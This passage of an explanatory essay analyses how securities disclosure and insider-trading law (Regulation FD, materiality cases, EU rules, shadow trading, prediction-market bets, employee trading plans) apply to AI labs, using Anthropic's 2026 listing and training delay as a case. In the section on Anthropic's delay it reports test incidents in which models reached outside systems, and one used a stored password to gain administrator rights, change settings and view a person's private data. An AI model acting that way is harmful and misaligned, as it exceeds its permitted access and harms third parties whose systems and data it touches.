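| Cloud partner that owns shares in the lab | Possibly, if the lab can foresee that the partner will trade. |

The cloud-partner case matters for Anthropic because it has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by what its prospectus calls "strategic business partners". These companies are the most likely to know early about a launch or a cancelled training run, and as shareholders they could fall under the rule. The rule doesn't cover staff meetings, even if every employee in the room owns stock, because it applies only to people outside the company.

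Regulation FD did not require Anthropic to publish internal data when it showed that data to METR, a recipient outside the rule. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine the data and interview staff, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report.

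For the same reason, the rule rarely justifies withholding a safety warning. A lab that finds a dangerous ability can tell the government, a software maker or a competitor without publishing anything, and a confidentiality agreement resolves nearly all the cases where the rule might be a problem. Separate AI safety laws may require some of those reports.

### What counts as material

Two Supreme Court decisions define "material". The first, TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), concerned a shareholder vote on selling a company's assets to its largest shareholder. The court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It rejected a looser test, under which anything a shareholder *might* find important would count, because that test would lead companies to protect themselves by burying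 shareholders in trivia.

Basic v. Levinson (1988) extended the test to people buying and selling shares, and to events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement missed the higher price. The court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. It told judges to weigh the event's probability and its likely size, relative to the company as a whole.

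Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion finds early signs in testing that an unreleased model could help novices build a biological weapon. If further tests confirm this, the lab will hold the model back for six months, and executives expect news of the delay to move the share price by 8%.

| Stage | Chance of a delay | Chance × size | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ambiguous test run | 5% | 0.4% | $6 billion |
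| Repeated runs agree | 30% | 2.4% | $36 billion |
| Outside testers confirm | 80% | 6.4% | $96 billion |
| Lab decides to delay | 100% | 8.0% | $120 billion |

The ambiguous run is probably not material. Six billion dollars is only a 0.4% move, too small to notice in a stock like Anthropic's, which fell 8.5% on its second day of trading. Confirmation by outside testers is almost certainly material. Lawyers would argue about whether the repeated runs are material, because the court set no numerical cut-off. A sensible lab would treat the result as material at that stage, because wrongly treating it as immaterial would do far more harm than the reverse mistake.

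The direction of the move doesn't matter. If a delay were equally likely to raise or lower the shares by 8%, the expected change would be zero, but investors would still want to know about the delay. A rise is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay.

The same finding can be material at a smaller company and immaterial at a larger one, because news that moves Anthropic's shares by 8% might move Alphabet's by half a per cent.

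A result from a small number of test runs may still be material. In Matrixx v. Siracusano (2011), a drug company had received reports that its cold remedy destroyed some users' sense of smell. It argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance a requirement. Investors, and sometimes regulators, care about alarming evidence before scientists are sure of it.

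### When silence is lawful

A company does not have to publish every material fact. In Basic, the court wrote that "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". "No comment" counts as silence, but a false denial does not, and that was the company's mistake in Basic. A duty to speak arises in a few situations.

Required filings are the most regular form of disclosure. Companies publish quarterly and annual reports, and must report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days. These events include bankruptcy, a change of auditor and a material cybersecurity incident, but the list has no entry for a test score or a training delay. The cybersecurity entry also fits AI incidents badly. It concerns incidents that put the company's own systems or data at risk, so if a lab's agents broke into another company's computers, the victim might have the clearer duty to report.

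Anthropic's prospectus included revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so its first periodic report will probably be the annual report, due around the end of March 2027. Until then, no scheduled filing would require it to discuss a new delay.

Before a company sells new shares or buys back existing ones, it must also disclose what it knows, or delay the sale or buyback. AI labs raise money often, so they will often face this duty.

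Half-truths cause the most trouble, because a company that chooses to speak must include whatever is needed to keep its statement from misleading people. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private data to outside developers, and decided not to announce it. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those reports, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI lab would take the same risk if it said its agents "could" escape their limits when they already had.

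The Supreme Court held in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024) that a pure omission is not fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule. An omission is pure if it doesn't make any of the company's statements misleading. This gives labs a perverse reason to write less about their models, because a detailed system card contains many statements that a later finding could make misleading.

Stock exchanges require more disclosure than federal law does. Except in unusual circumstances, Nasdaq requires listed companies to publish material information promptly, and to notify the exchange at least ten minutes ahead if they publish between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. New York time. But a company may generally delay publication as long as it can keep the information secret and publishing early would harm its plans. Investors generally can't sue over a breach, which weakens the rule.

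### The European rule

Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. It may delay only if immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay won't mislead the public, and the company can keep the information secret. It must explain any delay to its regulator afterwards, automatically or on request depending on the country.

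Drawn-out events made this rule hard to follow. In May 2005 Jürgen Schrempp, the head of the carmaker Daimler, told the chairman of its supervisory board that he was thinking of leaving. The board agreed to his departure on 28 July, Daimler announced it that day, and the shares jumped. Markus Geltl, an investor who had sold his shares earlier, sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that a step on the way to an event can itself be inside information. For the event itself, the court asked whether there was a realistic prospect of it happening. Unlike Basic, it did not let a large possible effect make up for a small probability.

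On that reading, the ambiguous run in the table above would probably not qualify in Europe, no matter how frightening the ability is. The repeated runs might qualify, and the company would then have to publish the results or formally justify each delay.

The EU's Listing Act changed this from 5 June 2026. A company in a drawn-out process now has to publish only the final event, such as the decision to postpone a model, and not the steps towards it. It must keep those steps secret and publish if it no longer can, and the ban on insider dealing still applies to them. The Act also replaced the condition about misleading the public with one that is easier to check, which is that the information held back must not contrast with the company's latest public communication on the same subject. A lab that had announced a spring launch could not delay disclosing a decision to cancel it.

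This approach suits AI results better than either older one. A lab could finish its tests before announcing anything, but it couldn't hold back a firm decision for months until an annual report was due. One drawback is that the conditions for delay centre on the company's own interests. A lab that wanted to give software makers time to repair a flaw would have to argue that early publication would hurt the lab too, which may be true but isn't its reason for waiting.

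Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, and the EU duty to publish applies to companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities in the EU. For now, the rule is therefore mainly a point of comparison rather than a constraint on any of the leading American labs.

### Quiet periods

Before a share offering, a company also may not build demand for its shares outside the official documents. American law bars offers to the general public until the company has filed a registration statement. After that, written offers must follow the rules for a prospectus, and sales must wait until the registration takes effect. Throughout this time, which lawyers call the quiet period, the company may still publish ordinary factual news for customers, in its usual form and at its usual times.

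An interview can easily cause trouble for a company about to list its shares. Google's founders talked to *Playboy* in the spring of 2004, and the magazine published the interview in August, just before Google's listing. Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what the founders had said.

Anthropic went through the same stages in 2026.

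| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Filed a confidential draft and announced it in a few lines, with no share count or price |
| September | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development |
| 26 October | Filed its prospectus publicly |
| 9 November | Launched the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Began its roadshow, the series of meetings with possible buyers |
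| 19 November | Started trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announced the training delay |

In its June notice, Anthropic cited the SEC rule it relied on, which permits a bare announcement of a planned offering. Its October notice (Anthropic, 2026) gave the stock symbol, the banks to contact for a prospectus and a reminder that nobody could buy shares yet. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that its biggest model launch of the autumn came one day before the roadshow. A company that launches models every few months can reasonably call that ordinary product news, but a launch so close to a sale also helps to sell shares, and the rules leave the distinction between product news and sales promotion to judgement.

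The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was more unusual. It was published while Anthropic had a confidential draft before the SEC, and it argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Calling for a slowdown is not a conventional sales pitch, although a reputation for caution may appeal to some buyers. The quiet period did not stop the chief executive from arguing publicly about safety policy.

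Companies usually stay cautious after trading begins as well. Dealers must give buyers the prospectus for 25 days after an exchange listing, here until about mid-December, and companies try not to publish anything inconsistent with it during that time. The November essay came out 11 days into that period.

### Where a company may publish

Regulation FD lets a company publish by filing a Form 8-K or by any other method "reasonably designed" to reach the public broadly. Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, tested the limits of this rule in July 2012 when he posted on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June, a first for the company. Netflix issued no press release and filed no Form 8-K. Its shares rose from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day.

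The SEC investigated and, in April 2013, published a report instead of bringing a case. It concluded that companies may announce material news on social media if they have told investors in advance which accounts to watch. Without that notice, an executive's personal page is unlikely to be an acceptable channel, even with more than 200,000 followers, because investors have no reason to expect company news there.

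DraftKings, a betting company, paid a $200,000 penalty in 2024 for breaking this rule. In July 2023, its public relations firm posted on the chief executive's personal X and LinkedIn accounts that the company was still seeing strong growth. DraftKings had the posts removed quickly but did not give the information to everyone until its earnings report a week later. Deleting a post doesn't undo the disclosure and may make things worse, because the people who saw it keep their advantage.

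Newly listed companies usually name their disclosure channels in the prospectus, typically an investor relations page, press releases, SEC filings and certain social media accounts. A lab should choose these channels more carefully than most companies do, because its researchers and executives often reveal results on their own accounts first.

### Anthropic's delay as a disclosure

The public first learned from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) noted that the company did not identify the model, give dates or say whether the launch would be delayed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier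 Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic did warn that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

The same filing described safety incidents in which four models reached outside computer systems during pre-release tests, because Anthropic and an external partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator rights on somebody else's system, changed settings and looked at a person's private data. Anthropic told the people affected, suspended some cybersecurity tests and found no evidence that the models had been trying to escape human oversight. This disclosure is far more specific than the usual warning that things might go wrong, and it protects the company from the complaint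 that Alphabet's shareholders made.

Other parts of the filing were much broader. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) highlighted its warning that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Investors can do little with a warning that general, but they can use "more than a month" in a forecast.

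On Monday 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on his own website. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted the same day in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights. He added that no incident had prompted it.

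*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The Associated Press reported that they closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, so more than half of the gain came after the opening rise. Unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had circulated all weekend, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the delay.

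The essay was published at a sensible time. The story by Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, is timestamped 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before the market opened. That is not long to absorb an essay of more than 4,000 words in which the delay is one passage among many, but it is better than publishing at noon.

The choice of website is harder to judge. Neither Nolan nor the Associated Press mentions an SEC filing alongside the essay, though one may exist, since reporters often ignore a short Form 8-K. Without a filing, the essay was an acceptable way to publish if Anthropic had told investors to watch Amodei's personal site. If it hadn't, Anthropic would have to argue that a page open to anybody, with national coverage before the market opened, reached the public as well as a press release would. Netflix had a much weaker argument,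 because its news was on Facebook for some time before the press noticed. Still, a two-paragraph filing at 9 a.m. would have removed the question with almost no effort.

It would also have fixed the wording. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN article, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but the passage StanislavKrym quoted is about training. The difference matters to investors because a halt to releases could reduce sales within weeks, while a training delay affects models that might not be ready for months.

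The delay in Amodei's essay was probably the one Anthropic had described in October, since both involved pretraining, lasted more than a month and had to do with weight theft. If so, investors already had the main fact, and the essay added the dates, the alignment work and the chance of an extension. But in October Anthropic described its delay as something that had already happened, and Amodei's ran from November. If Amodei's was a separate delay and Anthropic decided on it before the shares went on sale, the final prospectus should have covered it, assuming it was material.

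The essay also changed what outsiders knew about Anthropic's strategy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a unilateral delay. It was also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety work and would try out a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made, but whatever the law requires, investors who had relied on the October account needed the new one quickly.

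### Results that move other companies' shares

Regulation FD applies to information about the issuer "or its securities", but an AI result can matter more to another company's securities. Suppose an Anthropic executive tells a hedge fund that next month's model will rewrite old banking software for a tenth of the current price. Anthropic's own shares might hardly react, in which case the information isn't material to Anthropic and the rule doesn't apply. The fund could still bet against IBM, whose shares fell sharply on that prospect in February 2026.

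OpenAI has even more freedom, because Regulation FD doesn't bind it. If OpenAI had shown its pretraining record to a few fund managers a week before publishing it in November 2026, the rule would not have required it to tell anyone else, however much the record might have affected Nvidia's shares.

The European duty has a similar gap, since it covers only information that directly concerns the company. A carmaker knows few secrets that would move the shares of an unrelated bank, so lawmakers had little reason to write a wider rule. An AI lab, however, may know weeks ahead which software companies are about to face a cheap competitor.

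The SEC's best-known AI cases concern exaggeration. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. Such cases can deter a company from inflating a test score, but they don't settle whether it may describe an accurate one to a favoured fund. If the score matters mainly to other companies, the only remaining protection for ordinary investors is the law on who may trade.

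## Who may trade on a result that is not yet public?

US law does not ban people from trading with better information than the other side. Trading becomes illegal when the trader deceives someone who trusted them, so an Anthropic engineer, an outside tester and Anthropic itself can face different rules when trading on the same unpublished test score. The main rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities but does not mention insiders. Courts have decided case by case when trading without disclosing what you know counts as fraud.

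### Insiders and their own company's shares

The classical theory covers people who trade shares in the company they work for. They owe its shareholders a duty of trust, so they must either disclose what they know or not trade. An employee usually has no right to publish a lab's results, so the only option left is not to trade.

Suppose an Anthropic researcher knew about the November 2026 training delay and sold shares just before Amodei's essay, expecting a fall. If the delay was material, the sale was illegal, even though the shares then rose.

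The U.S. Supreme Court limited the theory in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that handled takeover documents. The bidders hid the companies' names until the final night, but he worked out the targets from other details, bought their shares and made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him on 17 counts. The court reversed the conviction because he did not work for the target companies and had no relationship with the people who sold him their shares. It held that having valuable information did not by itself create a duty to the whole market.

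Under that theory alone, a technician at a cloud company who noticed that Anthropic had cancelled a large computing order could freely sell Anthropic shares.

### People who learn a result in confidence

The misappropriation theory closes most of that gap. James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm that was advising Grand Metropolitan on a bid for Pillsbury. He did no work on the deal, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could be guilty of fraud because he had secretly used information that belonged to his firm and its client.

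The cloud technician would be in O'Hagan's position. So would an evaluator who tested an unreleased Anthropic model under a confidentiality agreement, found a dangerous ability and sold Anthropic shares. The source of the information does not need to have publicly traded shares, so an OpenAI employee can defraud OpenAI by secretly trading on its results.

The theory depends on deception, so a trader who tells the source of the information beforehand that they plan to trade does not violate this part of the law. An engineer who emailed their boss about a plan to bet against IBM would probably be fired and might lose a lawsuit under state law, but might have a defence to federal securities fraud.

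It is also unclear whether a promise to keep a secret includes a promise not to trade on it. Under an SEC rule, a confidentiality agreement is enough to create a duty not to trade. In 2009 a federal judge disagreed and dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013 without settling the legal question. That uncertainty is another reason for a lab to ask for both promises.

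### Trading in a related company

Most of the valuable secrets at an AI lab concern other companies' shares, so the case that matters most to lab employees is *SEC v. Panuwat* (2023), which involved two drug companies. Matthew Panuwat worked on acquisitions at Medivation, which sold a cancer drug. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Medivation's chief executive emailed Panuwat and 12 colleagues at 12:19 p.m. on 18 August 2016 to say that Pfizer wanted to agree a deal to buy the company that weekend. Seven minutes later, Panuwat began buying options that would pay off if shares in Incyte, another mid-sized cancer company, rose. He spent $116,905, and his orders made up between 70% and 84% of the day's trading in each option he bought. Pfizer announced the deal the following Monday, Incyte's shares rose 7.7%, and Panuwat made more than $100,000.

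Lawyers call this shadow trading. Panuwat argued that the two companies sold different drugs and that Incyte's shares had moved at least 7.7% on more than 400 days. The judge thought a jury could still find a connection, since analysts had written that a sale of Medivation would make Incyte more attractive to buyers. Medivation's policy also barred staff from using inside information to trade the shares of "another publicly traded company", and listed examples such as partners and competitors.

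The jury found him liable in April 2024. The judge upheld the verdict that September and imposed the maximum penalty of $321,197.40, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC's Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024). Freshfields noted that the judge refused to ban him from serving as a company officer.

Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 11 June 2026. The law firm Akin reported in *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and seemed to think that the list of examples was complete. If so, the policy covered Incyte only if it was one of the listed types, such as a competitor, which the two sides disputed at trial. Another judge doubted several of Panuwat's arguments. Akin expected him to win a new trial at most.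 The court had not ruled by 17 June and does not seem to have ruled by early December. If it sides with the SEC, it will be the first appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

Suppose an Anthropic engineer had known about the company's plans to promote its agents for rewriting old software and had bet against IBM in February 2026. Anthropic had no public shares then, so trading in related companies was the main way to profit on the stock market. The SEC would have better evidence of a connection than it had against Panuwat, because Gong measured an average 6.4% fall in IT-service firms' shares around the news. But the SEC would still need to show that the engineer broke a duty to Anthropic, and the wording of Anthropic's trading policy might decide that. A lab that wants to be sure its policy covers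 such trades should bar staff from using its confidential results to trade any security, rather than list the securities covered.

### When the lab itself trades

Suppose a lab knows that the model it will release in six weeks can replace a popular accounting program. It sells its shares in the company that makes the program, or borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. No court seems to have decided such a case, but the trade may well be lawful under US securities law.

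The lab owes no duty to the software company's shareholders, so the classical theory doesn't apply. It also isn't misusing anyone else's information, because the results are its own. In Chiarella the court noted an earlier ruling that a bidder may buy a target's shares before announcing its own bid, since it has no relationship of trust with the sellers. A lab that trades ahead of its own launch is in much the same position.

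Something similar has happened with security flaws. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found weaknesses in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and told the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares before publishing the findings.

Several facts could make the lab's trade unlawful.

- The software company had let the lab test the model on its private code, and the lab used what it learned. O'Hagan would then probably apply.
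- A partnership agreement barred the lab from trading the partner's shares. Breaking it would be a breach of contract at least.
- The lab had an executive on the software company's board. That person owes its shareholders a duty, and the lab could be liable for using what the executive learned there.
- The lab exaggerated the model's abilities to push the share price down, which is ordinary fraud.
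- The lab sold its own shares or raised money without telling investors about the bet, assuming the bet was large enough to matter to them.

European law is probably stricter than US law. The Market Abuse Regulation bans trading by anyone who has inside information and knows or should know that it is inside information, whether or not they broke a duty to get it. The information may concern a company only indirectly. A lab that used an unpublished result to bet against a software company listed in Frankfurt could be taking a serious legal risk.

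The argument for letting labs trade is that their sales push prices towards the right level sooner, so fewer people buy software shares at prices that are about to fall. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made the related point in 1971 that the inventor of the cotton gin could have profited by speculating in cotton land, even without a useful patent. Labs may also have ordinary reasons to sell shares, such as paying for computers.

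The case for a ban is stronger, mainly because the lab controls when its news comes out. It would earn the most by keeping the result secret until it had finished selling, then announcing it by surprise. That would give it a reason to delay warning the people whose jobs or products the model threatens, and to present the result in the most alarming way. Software companies would also hesitate to work with a lab that might bet against them.

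Giving up these profits would cost a lab little. A lab that bet $1 billion against IT-service firms around the February news would have earned about $64 million before costs from a 6.4% fall, a tiny sum for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A lab could promise to keep its spare cash in government bonds and broad funds, and to sell any other shares on a schedule it publishes in advance.

Lawmakers have a model for a legal ban on such trading. Under SEC Rule 14e-3, people who learn of a takeover bid from the bidder or the target may not trade until the news is public, even if they owe nobody a duty. But the rule exempts the bidder, and the SEC issued it under a law that applies only to takeover offers. A similar rule for AI results would probably need an act of Congress, and the rule would have to define which results it covers.

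### Bets on release dates

People who know a launch date can also profit without buying shares, by trading on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, which sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026), a $1 bet on Polymarket before Anthropic's listing would have won 71 cents if the company went public by the end of 2026, which implied a probability of about 58%. Traders on these sites also bet on when labs will release new models, and dozens or hundreds of employees know those dates in advance.

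In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, The Information reported. Nobody has shown publicly that the accounts' owners worked at OpenAI.

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the bets. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts since March 2023 as suspicious, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reprints much of Wired's report. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, another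 new account bet that he would return and made more than $16,000.

Unusual Whales chose the accounts by features such as their age, trading history and bet size. A newcomer who had read a leak would also fit those features, and one person can open 13 accounts. The browser bets are still hard to explain without some inside knowledge, but it's unclear from them how many people had it.

The largest case that has reached prosecutors involves Google, although not its AI models. On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with betting on Year in Search, the company's annual ranking of popular searches. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the office alleges that he used a Polymarket account called "AlphaRaccoon" to risk $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025,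 and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly got the data from an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. According to Fortune (2026), he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list of people, then added bets on the singer D4vd when Google's data showed D4vd ahead.

Google told Fortune that the tool was open to all employees. A frontier lab has the same difficulty when all its employees can try an unreleased model.

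Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, without names. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, other users suspected AlphaRaccoon of being an insider before the government did, and their suspicions helped the government's investigation.

### The law on bets

Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued him the same day. The CFTC (2026) wants him to give up the profits, compensate those harmed, pay a penalty and accept trading bans.

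The CFTC relied on Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Rule 180.1, which ban deceptive schemes connected with commodities, futures and swaps. Swaps are a broad class of contracts whose payments depend on some event or price. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Sues Engineer for Misappropriation of Data to Trade Event Contracts* explains that the CFTC treats Polymarket's contracts as swaps. The CFTC argues that Spagnuolo owed Google a duty to keep the search data secret and broke that duty by trading.

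Rule 180.1 takes much of its wording from Rule 10b-5, but it imposes no general duty to disclose private information or abstain from trading, because commodity markets have always relied on people trading with private knowledge. A grain company knows how much wheat is in its own silos and uses futures to hedge against price changes. It could not do so if it had to publish that knowledge first. A futures contract also has no shareholders to whom an insider could owe such a duty. The CFTC usually has to show that the trader misused someone else's information or deceived people in another way.

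A lab that bet on its own launch date would be using its own information, like the grain company. But unlike the grain company, it could decide the outcome by moving the launch, so it would risk breaking both the market's own rules and the separate ban on manipulating prices. An employee's case is simpler, because information about the launch date belongs to the employer.

A defendant could argue that a bet on a list of celebrities is not a swap, or that American law doesn't cover bets placed from Switzerland. The first argument would not defeat the wire-fraud charge, because under that charge confidential business information counts as the employer's property.

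### Do informed bets help everyone else?

Prediction markets at first defended insider trading. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told Axios that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The argument is that a price is useful because it reflects what people know, so if engineers who know the launch date can't bet, the price reflects only guesses and is a worse forecast for everyone who reads it.

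Insider betting does make the odds more accurate, at least in the last few days before an event, but other bettors lose the money that insiders win. If ordinary bettors expect to face insiders, they will bet less or stop, which leaves less money to attract anyone with information. Insiders also have a reason to keep quiet until they have placed their bets, and an employee with a large bet on a launch date might try to delay the launch or push it out before the safety tests are finished.

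Accurate prices are also more useful for some events than for others. Few people make better decisions because they learn two days early that GPT-5.2 is coming. Early news of a dangerous capability could help many people, but it could also help attackers, who might infer from a sudden rise in the price of "the lab will withhold its next model" that something was wrong before software makers had fixed it.

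Kalshi now bans and punishes insider trading. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the exchange fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended the editor for two years over about $4,000 of bets on the star's videos. The editor's employer then fired him. A fine of five times the amount staked could deter small bets, but an exchange can identify insiders only if it knows who its customers are and where they work.

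### Officials and outside testers

Government staff now learn about AI models before release, through voluntary testing, and learn about restrictions before labs do. The STOCK Act of 2012 makes clear that members of Congress and federal employees may not use nonpublic information from their jobs for private profit. Senior officials must also report most share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. An official who knew on 11 June 2026 that the government was about to restrict Fable 5, and who bought SpaceX shares the next morning, would probably have broken the law, and the public report of the trade would have come weeks later.

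A separate rule, which Congress added to commodities law in 2010, covers futures, options and swaps. It bars federal employees, and people who get confidential government information from them, from trading on that information. It is nicknamed the Eddie Murphy rule because Murphy's character in the 1983 film *Trading Places* helps to exploit a stolen government report on the orange crop.

The CFTC used it for the first time in April 2026, according to Intelligize, which cites the law firm Sidley. Master Sergeant Gannon Ken Van Dyke had helped plan the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors allege that he made more than $400,000 from 13 Polymarket bets related to the operation.

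The Eddie Murphy rule matters because fraud law protects government secrets less well than company secrets. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned fraud convictions over leaked plans for Medicare payments, partly because a regulator's confidential plans were not its property. The rule avoids that problem for bets and futures. It would cover a government tester who bet on whether a lab would delay its model, if the information came from the government's own testing and the bet counted as a swap.

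The two laws do not cover everyone who sees results early. Staff at METR are not federal employees, so their duties come mainly from their agreements with labs. The UK institute's testers are subject to British law. A researcher who buys ordinary access to a public model, finds a way past its safeguards and bets against the lab's shares may have broken no duty, as long as the published finding is accurate.

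### What employers can do

Companies usually go further than the law requires, because they would rather prevent a trade than defend it in court. A restricted list names companies whose shares staff may not trade. It suits a bank that is advising on one merger, but a new model could affect hundreds of companies, and adding IBM to the list would reveal to every employee what the model can do. A lab would do better with a permanent ban on individual stocks in software, chip and AI companies, which would reveal nothing about a new model. Staff could still own broad funds.

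Blackout periods bar trading at set times, usually from near the end of a quarter until the company reports earnings. They work for earnings because everyone knows when the sensitive information builds up. Like a Fed-style silence, they work less well for training runs, because the results don't arrive on a calendar.

Pre-clearance requires an employee to ask the company's lawyers before each trade. A lawyer can refuse for reasons the employee doesn't know, but only if someone has told the lawyer about the latest results. Pre-clearance also relies on staff to declare their trades.

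Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a person who doesn't have material nonpublic information can set up a plan that fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future share sales, so they make no decision at the time of sale. If they later learn such information, they have a defence against insider trading claims over the planned sales. Reuters (Mehraj, 23 July 2026) relayed a report in The Information that Anthropic was considering such plans for all employees once it went public. Most companies use them only for executives and some finance and legal staff. The Information could not learn whether Anthropic had decided.

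Trading plans set up in advance suit a lab where almost everyone may know something important. Sales on a fixed schedule reveal little about what the seller knows, and staff can still turn their shares into money. But employees must adopt a plan when they know nothing material, which may be rare at a frontier lab. Since 2023 directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading, but other employees wait only 30. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published the system card, so an employee who wrongly adopted a plan on the first day could have begun selling before the public knew. A longer wait, perhaps 90 days for everyone, would help.

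An employee can also cancel a trading plan after hearing good news. Deciding not to sell isn't a trade, so insider trading law is hard to apply to it, although repeated cancellations would weaken the defence the plan provides. A lab could allow cancellations only in an emergency.

Preset plans cover only the employer's shares. Intelligize points out that Anthropic's would not stop someone from betting on Kalshi on a model's release date. Some companies have started to cover prediction markets in their policies. Smith & Wesson, the gun maker, bars staff from any bet connected with the company, while OpenAI bars bets only where inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage. Smith & Wesson's rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what the employee knew, and OpenAI's staff would give up only a pastime under it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also recommends that people in sensitive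 jobs disclose their prediction-market accounts. That would help with honest or careless employees, but a determined insider can open a new account in minutes or tell a friend the release date.

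## Who should see a result before the public, and on what terms?

The simplest way to stop people trading on an unpublished result is to tell fewer people. But some outsiders need to know early because they can do things the lab can't do alone, such as patching a browser or checking the lab's conclusions. Labs share results early with five groups.

| Recipient | Why they hear early | Usual lead time | Main danger |
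|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | They know about threats that labs can't see | Up to about 30 days | Testing turns into permission |
| External evaluators | They check the lab's claims | One to four weeks | The lab controls what they publish |
| Defenders | They have to fix a flaw | 90 days by custom | Word gets out before the fix |
| Chosen customers | They try the model on real work | Days to two weeks | A head start on competitors |
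| Journalists | They can report accurately on launch day | About a day | A broken embargo |

Apart from the 90 days, these lead times come from a few launches in 2025 and 2026. There are large exceptions, such as the nine weeks Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview.

### When testing turns into permission

Government testers have a good claim to see a result first. Their weapons and intelligence specialists know things they can't share with a lab, so they may spot a danger the lab missed. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 was meant for that kind of testing, but by the end of the month the government was also choosing a lab's customers.

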